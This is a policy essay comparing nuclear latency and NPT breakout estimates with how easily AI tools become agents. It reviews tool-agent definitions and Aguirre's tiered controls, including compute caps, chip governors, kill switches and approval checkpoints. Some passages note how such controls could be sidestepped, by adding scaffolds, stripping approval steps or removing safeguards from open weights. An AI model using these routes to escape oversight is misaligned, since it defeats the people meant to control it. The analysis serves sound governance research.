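# Nuclear latency and the conversion of AI tools into agents: how far each permitted technology is from the forbidden one

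## Civilian nuclear power, AI tools and the argument that links them

A country that runs nuclear power stations already has some of what it would need to build a nuclear bomb. Specialists use the term nuclear latency to describe both a non-nuclear-armed state's possession of technology and material it could use to build nuclear weapons and the time it would need to build them. International efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend heavily on that time. If the remaining steps take long enough, and inspectors can see a state taking them, other governments have a chance to intervene before a bomb exists.

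Some people who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) favor a similar arrangement. They would permit AI tools, which answer or compute on request and leave a person to choose and carry out any action. They would forbid AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by acting and adjusting to the results, or at least the most capable agents. Such a set of rules is a tool-only regime.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that developers build what he calls "Tool AI" and that governments bar systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He counts a competent agent as a tool if it is narrow and controllable, so his ban would still allow some autonomy. Nuclear technology is first on his list of things that societies have already limited. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works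 that also draw on the nuclear case for lessons about governing AI.

The obvious worry is that an AI tool may be closer to an agent than a civilian nuclear power programme is to a bomb. A state needs industrial plant to move from nuclear power to a weapon, while a programmer may need only a short piece of software, or a modest amount of further training, to turn a tool into an agent.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges

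The basic rules on the nuclear side come from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promise about weapons. All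 parties also undertake to help one another with equipment, materials and know-how.

Article II bans the weapon, but nothing in the treaty bans the two industrial processes that yield bomb material. A state may run both under inspection and remain in good standing. It may also leave the treaty under Article X, which requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the state's supreme interests at risk. A government can therefore go a fair way towards a bomb without breaking any promise, and the treaty's drafters relied on inspection to detect when it goes further.

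### Why the same plants serve fuel and bombs

The first of the two processes is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning a uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the slightly heavier ones.

The level of enrichment determines what the uranium can be used for. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. Uranium above 20 per cent is called highly enriched, and above about 90 per cent it is called weapon-grade. Reactor fuel is unsuitable for a bomb because the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, increases as enrichment falls. At reactor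 grade, that amount is far too bulky to deliver. But centrifuges have no built-in limit on enrichment, and an operator can enrich the product further by feeding it back through them. Even uranium enriched to 90 per cent has a civilian use, since some research reactors use it to make medical isotopes.

The second process is reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves spent fuel and separates its parts chemically. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. The plutonium is hard to extract at first because it is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. Operators have legitimate civilian reasons to reprocess, since they recover usable uranium and have less waste to store, but some forms of reprocessing also leave them with separated plutonium. *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* explains that the IAEA puts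 separated material in its own category because it needs substantially less time and processing before use in a weapon than the same material still mixed with fission products.

A country that only wants electricity doesn't need to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018, updated 2025), fuel is readily available on the international market, the world has more enrichment capacity than its reactors require, and building an enrichment plant costs billions of dollars. Burying spent fuel is also cheaper than reprocessing it.

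This lets governments set limits where the treaty itself sets none. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, singles out enrichment and reprocessing plants in its revised guidelines, which the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012) reproduces. Under them, suppliers should not authorise the transfer of such plants unless the buyer, at a minimum, belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. Exporters therefore restrict the two steps that matter most for a weapon, while reactors spread fairly freely.

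Inspectors also get early notice of the plants that a state declares. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the agency preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concedes that governments may still be able to hide material or facilities. To help it find undeclared activity, the IAEA offers a voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which was in force in 143 states by October 2024.

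### How developers make a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT, is a set of numbers called weights. Each weight fixes the strength of a connection inside a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them during training by repeatedly measuring the error in the model's output and adjusting the weights to reduce it.

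The stages of training differ enormously in cost. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in trillions of fragments of text, often with images and sound. To do this well across so much material, the model has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a good deal of programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

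"Compute" refers to both this calculation and the hardware that performs it. Developers count the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He estimates that if everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

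Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training the existing weights further on a set of examples that is small compared with the pretraining data. A hospital group might use a large collection of radiological images, and a company that wants a chatbot uses samples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives it examples to copy. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code runs.

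These later stages need much less compute than pretraining, and sometimes very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated with a leading model. It also says that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. The hundreds of millions of dollars are the cost of developing a model from scratch, so they tell us little about what the later stages would cost someone who already has a base model.

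An AI product combines a model with other software. GPT-5 is a model, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. This software can include a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds a model results, gives it tools and memory, and runs it in a loop. Adding a scaffold does not change the model's weights.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Trained weights are a computer file. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer who has trained one model, or anyone else who gets the file, can have a thousand copies by the end of the week, whereas a state that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb must do the same work again for a second.

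Aguirre very roughly estimates that one copy needs hardware capable of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to keep pace with a human reader or writer, and he notes that efficiency gains have since lowered this figure. At the low end of his ranges for training and running, the compute used to train the model would run one copy for about 300 years.

Many developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and nobody can recall them once they are out. Hatz reports that even researchers who favour treating AI chips somewhat like uranium concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls.

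### The argument in five premises

The reasoning that leads from nuclear power to AI tools usually stays implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Governments can permit the benign form of a technology while they ban its dangerous form.
2. A rule of that kind works if the step from the permitted form to the banned one is slow, costly and visible.
3. Nuclear technology met that condition well enough.
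4. AI tools meet it too. (A sceptic holds that they do not.)
5. So tool-only rules can hold. (A sceptic concludes that they cannot.)

Supporters and sceptics can accept the same first three lines of the argument and disagree about the fourth. But the sceptic's version has a gap. Under premise 2, a slow, costly and visible step is enough to make a rule work, but a rule might hold for some other reason even if the step is quick, cheap and hidden. Aguirre, for example, does not rely on distance alone. He also wants strict liability for harm from the most dangerous systems, and caps on the compute used to run AI as well as to train it. To conclude that the rule cannot work, a sceptic has to read the "if" in premise 2 as "only if", a much stronger claim that needs its own defence.

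Premise 3 is also odd because the supporter's conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4 without it. It serves instead as evidence for premise 2, since the nuclear record is a large part of anyone's reason for believing that premise. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control of atomic energy, on the difficulty of relying on a single case and on possible biases in what the archives preserve.

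In reply to this, Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear comparison do not need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers borrow its vocabulary or look to it for warnings, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. I think she is right about much of the literature she reviews, but her reply does not defend the argument above, which needs the two cases to be alike in one specific respect.

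One adjective in premise 2 can also apply without the others. A slow step gives no warning if nobody sees it, and a costly one may stop a small group while barely hindering a large state. So the premises require separate questions.

Premise 1 depends on whether a line can be drawn between tools and agents. It also depends on whether agency is the right thing to ban, since agency may not be to AI what the bomb is to nuclear power.

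Testing premise 2 means identifying the slowest and hardest step towards the forbidden object, because that step sets the total time. Testing premise 3 means using records and measurements to establish how near a civilian programme brings a state to a bomb, how long it takes to turn each form of nuclear material into bomb components, and whether inspectors would find out in time.

Premise 4 requires the same measurements for AI. These include how much code, money and training it takes to turn a tool into an agent, and how easily users can remove the restrictions from a model once its developer has released it. It also matters whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that every nuclear bomb requires. Two nuclear concepts bear on both premises 3 and 4. Breakout time is the time a state needs, after deciding to break the rules, to produce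 enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Proliferation resistance refers to the features of a nuclear system that impede its use for weapons, and it is relevant because AI designers might be able to lengthen a step that is short today.

Premise 5 depends on how the answers combine, and above all on whether a tool-only regime could survive if converting tools into agents took many resources but little time, or was slow but undetectable.

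## How far a civilian nuclear programme is from a bomb

Estimates of how far a civilian nuclear programme is from a bomb depend heavily on what is measured. In an early count, the political scientist Stephen Meyer found 34 "nuclear-capable" countries in 1982. Richard Stoll updated Meyer's figures and counted 48 for 1992. Both looked for signs of industrial and scientific strength, such as steel output, nitric acid production and three years' experience with a research reactor, rather than asking directly whether a country could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, shows that this approach can go badly wrong. Jo and Gartzke's revised version placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a device in 2006.

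Sagan argues that these scholars were measuring self-sufficiency, a country's ability to build a weapon eventually without any help from abroad. No nuclear-armed state has done that. Even the United States and the Soviet Union had help from foreign scientists or spies. Sagan uses "latency" only for how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current level of technology if it chose to. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) uses the word for having a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, which is easier to check. The two usages are related because the plants a state already has largely determine how much time it still needs. An exact statement of latency also specifies whether the goal is one crude device or a warhead that fits on a missile, which takes longer.

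Latency in this sense implies no particular intention, whereas hedging means deliberately keeping the weapons option open. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) follows the political scientist Vipin Narang in distinguishing hedging from hiding and sprinting, which are both active weapons programmes. A hedging state builds advanced capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state pursues a weapon in secret, and a sprinting state tries to build one as quickly as possible.

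Historians can sometimes date the start of a nuclear weapons programme to a decision. Jo and Gartzke date the American programme to January 1942, when President Roosevelt authorised a plan to develop nuclear weapons, and the Soviet one to February 1943, when the State Defense Committee resolved to start. For suspect states they use the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased. That is a much weaker sign, because a government that only wants reactor fuel also expands its plants. Some governments haven't decided whether to build a bomb, which Sagan, following the scholar Itty Abraham, calls nuclear ambivalence.

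### What remains to be done from each starting point

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, turn it into metal components and build an explosive assembly around them. To be confident in the design it also has to test it, and to threaten anyone it needs a means of delivery. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) calls obtaining the material by far the most difficult step.

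Sagan reviews three technical studies that estimate how long this work takes. In the 1977 book *Swords from Plowshares*, a team led by Albert Wohlstetter made engineering estimates based on American experience. In 2005, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined the history of national enrichment and reprocessing programmes, including the failed ones. A year later, Robert Harney and colleagues drew up a schedule of 196 tasks for turning 120 tonnes of uranium concentrate into finished weapons. Two more recent figures, for states closer to a bomb, come from an article by Fuhrmann on the security website War on the Rocks and, for Iran, from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

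| Starting point | Steps that remain | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor only | Often a larger reactor; a reprocessing or enrichment plant; metal components; explosive assembly; testing; delivery | 4 years (Wohlstetter's team); 6 years or more if the state has no reactor at all |
| Power reactors on imported fuel | A reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, or an enrichment plant; then metal, assembly, testing and delivery | 4 years (Wohlstetter's team) |
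| Own enrichment or reprocessing plant | Production of bomb material; then metal, assembly, testing and delivery | Perhaps a few months (War on the Rocks); about 4 years from a prototype enrichment plant (Harney and colleagues) |
| Stock of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Metal, assembly, testing and delivery | 1 year (Wohlstetter's team); about a year, according to former US officials (Arms Control Association) |

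The four-year figures look too short. They are based on a state doing all the other work while it builds a reprocessing plant, but, as Sagan points out, it cannot make plutonium metal until the plant has produced some plutonium. Countries have also taken longer in practice. Pacific Northwest found that they took ten years on average to get significant quantities of material from reprocessing, and 14 years from centrifuges. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuges, only seven produced more than a few grams.

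Wohlstetter's team assumed American competence, American urgency and no serious obstruction from outside. The averages mix rich industrial states with poor ones, and programmes from before export controls were tightened with later ones. A planner could not safely use either figure as a forecast for a particular country, though the averages are at least based on actual programmes.

For a state with its own enrichment plant, estimates range from a few months to four years, mostly because they rest on different assumptions. Harney and colleagues based their schedule on the practice of the American weapons laboratories, allowing 40 weeks to finalise the design and 24 to build a mock-up to check that the weapon fits its delivery vehicle. Sagan objects that a government in a hurry could cut much of this, especially if it had bought a design or done the preparatory work in secret. Harney and colleagues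 also assumed a prototype plant, which presumably yields material more slowly than a commercial one. Even their crash programme, which starts from uranium concentrate and aims at six weapons, takes 260 weeks, compared with 338 at a normal pace.

Estimates of how long a state needs to build a bomb once it has the material agree more closely, though they rest on less evidence. The IAEA's conversion times cover only the step to metal components, after which the state must still assemble the bomb and, for most purposes, build a missile warhead. The Arms Control Association also cites a leaked Israeli assessment of 2020 that gave Iran six months to produce the material and about two years to have a bomb, which implies about a year and a half for the rest if the stages follow one another. A test would add time and would very likely be noticed. The other late stages are harder to detect because,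 as Allison and Herzog explain, a state can carry them out in small laboratories or scattered facilities. These stages are also short, so inspectors who wait for them have little time to detect the work.

### South Africa

In 1977 Wohlstetter's team listed nine non-nuclear states that already had full access to the material for a bomb: Japan, West Germany, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Sweden, Taiwan and South Africa. The team estimated that all nine were within a year of a weapon. Sagan writes that South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s. The other eight have no nuclear weapons of their own today.

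The one-year estimate started from a government's decision to build a weapon, and it assumed that engineers would convert the material, design the weapon, make it and prepare a test all at the same time. It did not predict that any government would make that decision, so the same figure applied to the one that went ahead and the eight that did not.

South Africa also kept much of its nuclear latency after it disarmed. It gave up its weapons and then joined the NPT, as Lodgaard notes in a review of Fuhrmann's book. In 2002, by Sagan's account, it still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection, enough for roughly 20 bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg each. It also had people who had built six weapons before, yet it was a non-nuclear-weapon state in good standing. Under Jo and Gartzke's scoring, it lacked the full capacity to build a bomb because it had too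 few chemical engineers and made too little nitric acid.

### Japan

For decades Japan has had the means to build a nuclear weapon, but it has not built one. From the mid-1970s it developed a civilian programme to reduce its dependence on imported fossil fuel, and chose a fuel cycle based on reprocessing and plutonium. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) states that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has such a fuel cycle on that scale. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Barnabie and Burnie, 2005) puts Japan's plutonium stock at 45,000 kg and growing, which is enough for more than 5,600 bombs at 8 kg each, the IAEA's planning figure.

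Estimates of how long a Japanese bomb would take are all over the place:

- **Overnight, or a long weekend.** Asia Times reports that Joe Biden, as US vice president, told Xi Jinping in 2016 that Japan could build a bomb "overnight". Acton (2007), in *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb*, passes on the weekend figure from a speech by Gary Sick, who had it from unnamed experts, and is plainly amused by the word "experts".
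- **Weeks to a year.** A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) collects examples, among them Paul Leventhal's view that most countries think Japan could do it in "weeks to months, if not days". Six months is the favourite. A senior lawmaker gave Reuters that figure again in 2025.
- **A couple of years.** In the same Reuters report, which appears as Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), the think tank's Jennifer Kavanagh says that Japan could have a device small enough for a missile within that time.
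- **At least three to five years.** This is the figure in an internal Japanese study that the newspaper *Sankei* reported in 2006, with a cost of $1.68 billion to $2.52 billion. The government denied that the study existed, as Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006) records.

Much of the variation in estimates for Japan comes from different end points. In Sagan's account of the internal study, Japan builds a breeder reactor, expands its reprocessing plant and makes a prototype of a miniaturised warhead to counter North Korea. People who say six months usually mean one device of some kind. The two estimates could therefore differ by a factor of ten even if they assumed the same Japanese engineering ability.

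Analysts may also disagree about the material. Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors. The scholar Matake Kamiya, quoted by the Nautilus Institute, writes that small-scale bomb production with reactor-grade plutonium may be possible, but that experts generally consider the process extremely dangerous. An analyst who assumes Japan could use its existing stock will estimate a shorter time to a bomb than one who assumes it would produce better plutonium first. The wish for better plutonium might also be why the officials behind the internal study wanted a breeder reactor.

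Some speakers also have political reasons to give a short estimate of how long Japan would need to build a bomb. Albessard reads the claims of conservative Japanese politicians partly as signals to adversaries and to the United States, an ally from which Tokyo wants firmer guarantees. Both audiences pay more attention to a short estimate. Biden had a reason to give one too, since he was pressing China to restrain North Korea.

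Claims that Japan could build a bomb overnight or in a weekend deserve very little weight. They come with no argument, and Albessard lists several things Japan has not fully mastered, including detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation. Six months to a year for one crude device is more plausible and fits general estimates for a state that already has the fissile material. However, people who repeat this figure rarely explain how they reached it.

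Japan has reasons for restraint beyond these remaining steps. Officials in the foreign and defence ministries studied the nuclear option more than once, most notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and each time found that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A 1955 law limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, most of the public is opposed, and a weapons programme could damage the alliance with the United States. Albessard adds that Japan could not run such a programme without China, North Korea or Russia finding out or retaliating. Japan would therefore be vulnerable while it built a bomb, even if the work were quick. Japan is certainly latent, but Albessard considers it impossible to prove a deliberate latency strategy at the highest level, so the country can only arguably be called a hedger.

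### How many states have come this close

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, built the Nuclear Latency dataset to replace the old industrial scores with a list of actual plants. They searched the public record for each of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources before adding a plant. They found 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants for the years 1939 to 2012. By their definition, 31 countries had developed the capacity to build a bomb, and ten of those went on to acquire an arsenal. Later counts are slightly higher, with 32 states in Whitlark and Mehta, and 33 states and about 250 sites in Fuhrmann's 2024 talk.

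Ten out of 31 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition counts any country with a working plant, even a laboratory that makes a few grams. Lodgaard reports a finer breakdown from Fuhrmann's book. Thirteen states reached only partial latency, meaning gram quantities in a laboratory. Ten could produce enough material for at least one bomb but did not build weapons, and another ten did build them. So half of the states able to make a bomb's worth of material built weapons.

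Neither fraction is the chance that a civilian programme will end in a bomb, because 22 of the 31 countries in the 2015 dataset had built at least one of their plants partly or wholly for military purposes, and some had wanted a weapon from the start. The dataset is better evidence of how varied the latent states are, since it includes both the Netherlands, with commercial enrichment plants, and Algeria, with a single facility. The 38 countries that had a research reactor but never pursued either technology are further from a bomb.

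Almost all of these countries make the same promise under the NPT, but some could build a weapon much sooner than others. Jamaica, which has a research reactor, is years from a bomb on any estimate. Japan may be months away, or weeks if Leventhal's sources are right. Other governments would have plenty of time to react if Jamaica tried to build a bomb, but rather little if Japan did. Japan has kept its promise mainly because successive governments did not want a bomb and could not have built one unnoticed.

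## Where a tool ends and an agent begins

Fuhrmann and Tkach could count the countries with an enrichment or reprocessing plant because people broadly agree on what such a plant is. AI agents are harder to count. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted definition of "agent" when they compiled *The AI Agent Index*, a list of agents in use at the end of 2024, and they chose not to add one. They looked instead for systems that combined four properties to a significant degree: reaching a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, acting as if pursuing an objective, and planning over many steps.

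Casper and colleagues catalogued sixty-seven systems, including a few by judgement call. They excluded anything without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT had at the time, but used their discretion to include OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced but not released. They also excluded AutoGPT, which they classed as a framework for developing agents. That exclusion is reasonable in a catalogue, but a government that banned agents could hardly exempt software for making them.

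### Displaying an answer or acting on it

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his review of that charity. The institute's staff feared that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and Karnofsky objected that they took for granted that such an AI would be an agent.

His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and so on, shows the user the best one, and stops there. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to the last instruction in a short program:

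1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D.
2. In a tool, explain the calculation to the user, including A, its likely effects and other good options. In an agent, carry out A.

He thought that nearly all modern software kept working out an answer separate from acting on it, so a programmer could have the software either act on the answer or display it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it could instead have displayed its best candidates with a score beside each.

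Karnofsky was recommending a safer design, not drafting a law. A law based on his definition would forbid the instruction to carry out action A. That rule would be precise, but a programmer could still add the instruction to a tool built without it. Karnofsky knew that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and he proposed stopping them with security measures, which he did not describe.

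The definition is also less strict when a tool needs more data. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed and recommends any further collection to the user. But he would let it take some simple, pre-approved actions to fetch data, and let people stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Each concession is sensible, but after enough of them the system would be deciding what to look up, looking it up and using the result to decide what to do next.

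In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute renamed the proposed tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The new name emphasizes that such a tool already does the planning, which is much of an agent's work.

Language models fit Karnofsky's scheme awkwardly. Programmers wrote the rule that a route planner uses to score routes, but nobody can identify which of a language model's weights compute A, or determine P by inspecting the model. Producing an output can still be separated from acting on it. If a model writes a command that deletes a file, the software around it can either show the command to a person or run it. But this separation doesn't provide the transparent view of the system's reasoning that Karnofsky counted among a tool's main advantages.

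### The agentic loop

More recent definitions focus on what a system does after it acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats this loop.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model proposes running the program's tests, and the surrounding software runs them and feeds the error message back to the model. The model then proposes a change, the software makes it and runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs this loop a harness and reserve "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory, though other people use either word for both together.

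This definition and Karnofsky's can classify the same program differently. If a program books the cheapest flight it finds and then stops, Karnofsky would call it an agent because it has carried out an action. Reid and colleagues would not, because it never checks the result.

A ban on loops would also cover far too much. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all have loops. They single out agents based on language models because those agents are general-purpose. A workable rule would therefore have to mention breadth or ability as well as the loop.

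### What Aguirre would permit

Aguirre builds both into his proposal. He grades a system as weak or strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the rules tighten as the strengths add up:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
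| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level, a kill switch nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The caps are 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running a system. The training cap is about ten times the top of Aguirre's range for the leading models of early 2025. Only tier 4 is banned outright, and an international agreement could lift that ban. A system that is strong in all three respects but below the caps would be legal if its developer could supply the guarantee.

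Aguirre expects few developers to try. Until regulation is ready, he would rely on strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm whether or not it was at fault. Everyone responsible for the product would share that liability, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little compute, or was guaranteed to be controllable.

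The definition of "passive" covers conversion by requiring that a system be very limited in its ability to act or perform complex tasks without direct human control "even under modest modification". A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight or "can easily be made to" do so. A developer therefore can't escape the rules by selling a capable model without its scaffold.

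The drawback is that the classification depends on what other people could do with the model. Aguirre gives no measure of "easily" or "modest", and leaves the standards to company consortia working with NGOs and government agencies. He also concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. But smart, general, passive oracles are among the main things he promises people could keep, and if the footnote is right, the strongest models might not qualify.

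Aguirre lists GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous, although he says elsewhere that software wrappers can turn language models into agents. The two statements are compatible if GPT-4 makes too many mistakes to be much of an agent. He notes that a model attempting a 20-step task must get each step right about 97 per cent of the time to finish correctly half the time. A chatbot could therefore become strongly autonomous under his definition by becoming more reliable, even if its developer packaged it the same way.

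Aguirre also permits composite systems, in which several AI and ordinary software components work together under human supervision. The combined system may be both general and highly capable. An inspector would have to establish how much control people actually had, because an agent is also a model joined to other software and the parts alone would not distinguish the permitted system from the forbidden one.

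The proposal relies mainly on hardware for enforcement. Developers would register training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Chips in large clusters would report their use to an international agency modelled on the IAEA, and would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. Anyone who fine-tunes a model must add the new compute to the total its original developer used. But a scaffold adds nothing to the training total, and it affects the running rate only if the system calculates faster. Compute is the easiest part of the proposal to verify, but it doesn't measure agency. A tool could become an agent without getting closer to the training cap, and a completely passive system above the cap would still be illegal.

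Copies outside the developer's control are a further difficulty. Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on public release because users can probably remove any built-in safety measures (*Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, Keep The Future Human). His licensing scheme would make no exception for open-weight models.

### Degrees of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replaces the single line with a scale based on what the user does. Its example is an agent that helps to research and write a report:

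- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or suggestions.
- Level 2, collaborator: they share the planning and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and advice.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
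- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, its tools and its environment are the same at every level of the scale. On this view autonomy is a design decision, and a developer can give a very capable agent little of it by making the agent consult the user before each action. A tool-only regime could adopt the scale and ban everything above a chosen level. The essay instead proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer be required to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the environment.

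The essay suggests assigning a level by giving the agent a task with no help, then adding help until it succeeds. But an agent would get the same score whether it needs help because its software makes it wait for permission or because it isn't good enough to work alone. The difference is crucial for a regulator worried about conversion, since a programmer can remove a request for permission much more easily than add a missing ability.

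The essay's "user" can also be another AI. An agent that consulted a second program before every step could score low on the scale with no person involved, so a law would have to specify a human user.

### How the definitions sort particular systems

Aguirre himself classes self-driving cars, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and GPT-4. The other entries below apply each definition as its authors word it.

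| System | Karnofsky | Agentic loop | Aguirre | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Tool | No | Narrow and passive | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Yes | Autonomous but narrow | 4 or 5 |
| Protein-structure predictor | Tool | No | Expert-level but narrow and passive | 1 |
| Chatbot that only answers | Tool | No | General; also autonomous if others can easily make it act | 1 |
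| The same chatbot, run in a loop by its user | Agent | Yes | Same as for the chatbot alone | 4 or 5 |
| Coding assistant with a person approving every step | Borderline | Yes | General; also autonomous if the user can easily remove the approvals | 1 to 3 |

A route planner and a self-driving car may calculate the same route, but the car also drives it. A simple ban on agents would take such cars off the road. Aguirre would leave them under the regulation they already face because they are "narrow", meaning they do only one kind of thing. The term is a little imprecise even here, since he observes that driving safely takes extensive knowledge of the real world.

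AlphaFold is easy to classify. It predicts protein shapes at expert level, was trained with roughly a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and takes no action based on its predictions. It falls on the permitted side of all four definitions, although Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were just as narrow and passive, because the knowledge itself could be dangerous.

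The two chatbot rows describe the same weights. Under the definitions from Karnofsky and from Reid and colleagues, the chatbot becomes an agent when the user starts the loop and a tool again when the user stops it. Aguirre's classification doesn't change, because he already considers whether someone could easily start the loop. His definition is therefore the most useful for preventing conversion, but also the most likely to include chatbots that nobody has converted.

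Coding assistants are the hardest to classify. A person approves every action, so the choice formally remains human, and the Knight Institute's scale gives the assistant a low level. Reid and colleagues would still call it an agent, since the approval checkpoints are a feature of the harness and the loop runs with or without them. The difference also depends on the user. The Knight Institute essay raises the problem of users who lose interest and approve actions without much care, and if they stop reading the requests altogether, the assistant is autonomous in practice.

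### What an inspector could examine

Aguirre's definition is mostly about the model's weights. Inspectors can't tell from the weights alone whether a model is capable of acting as an agent, so they would have to put it in a good scaffold and test what it could do. If it failed to act as an agent, that would prove little, because somebody might write a better scaffold next month. Training records could reveal more, particularly if they showed that the developer had trained the model to use tools and carry out long tasks.

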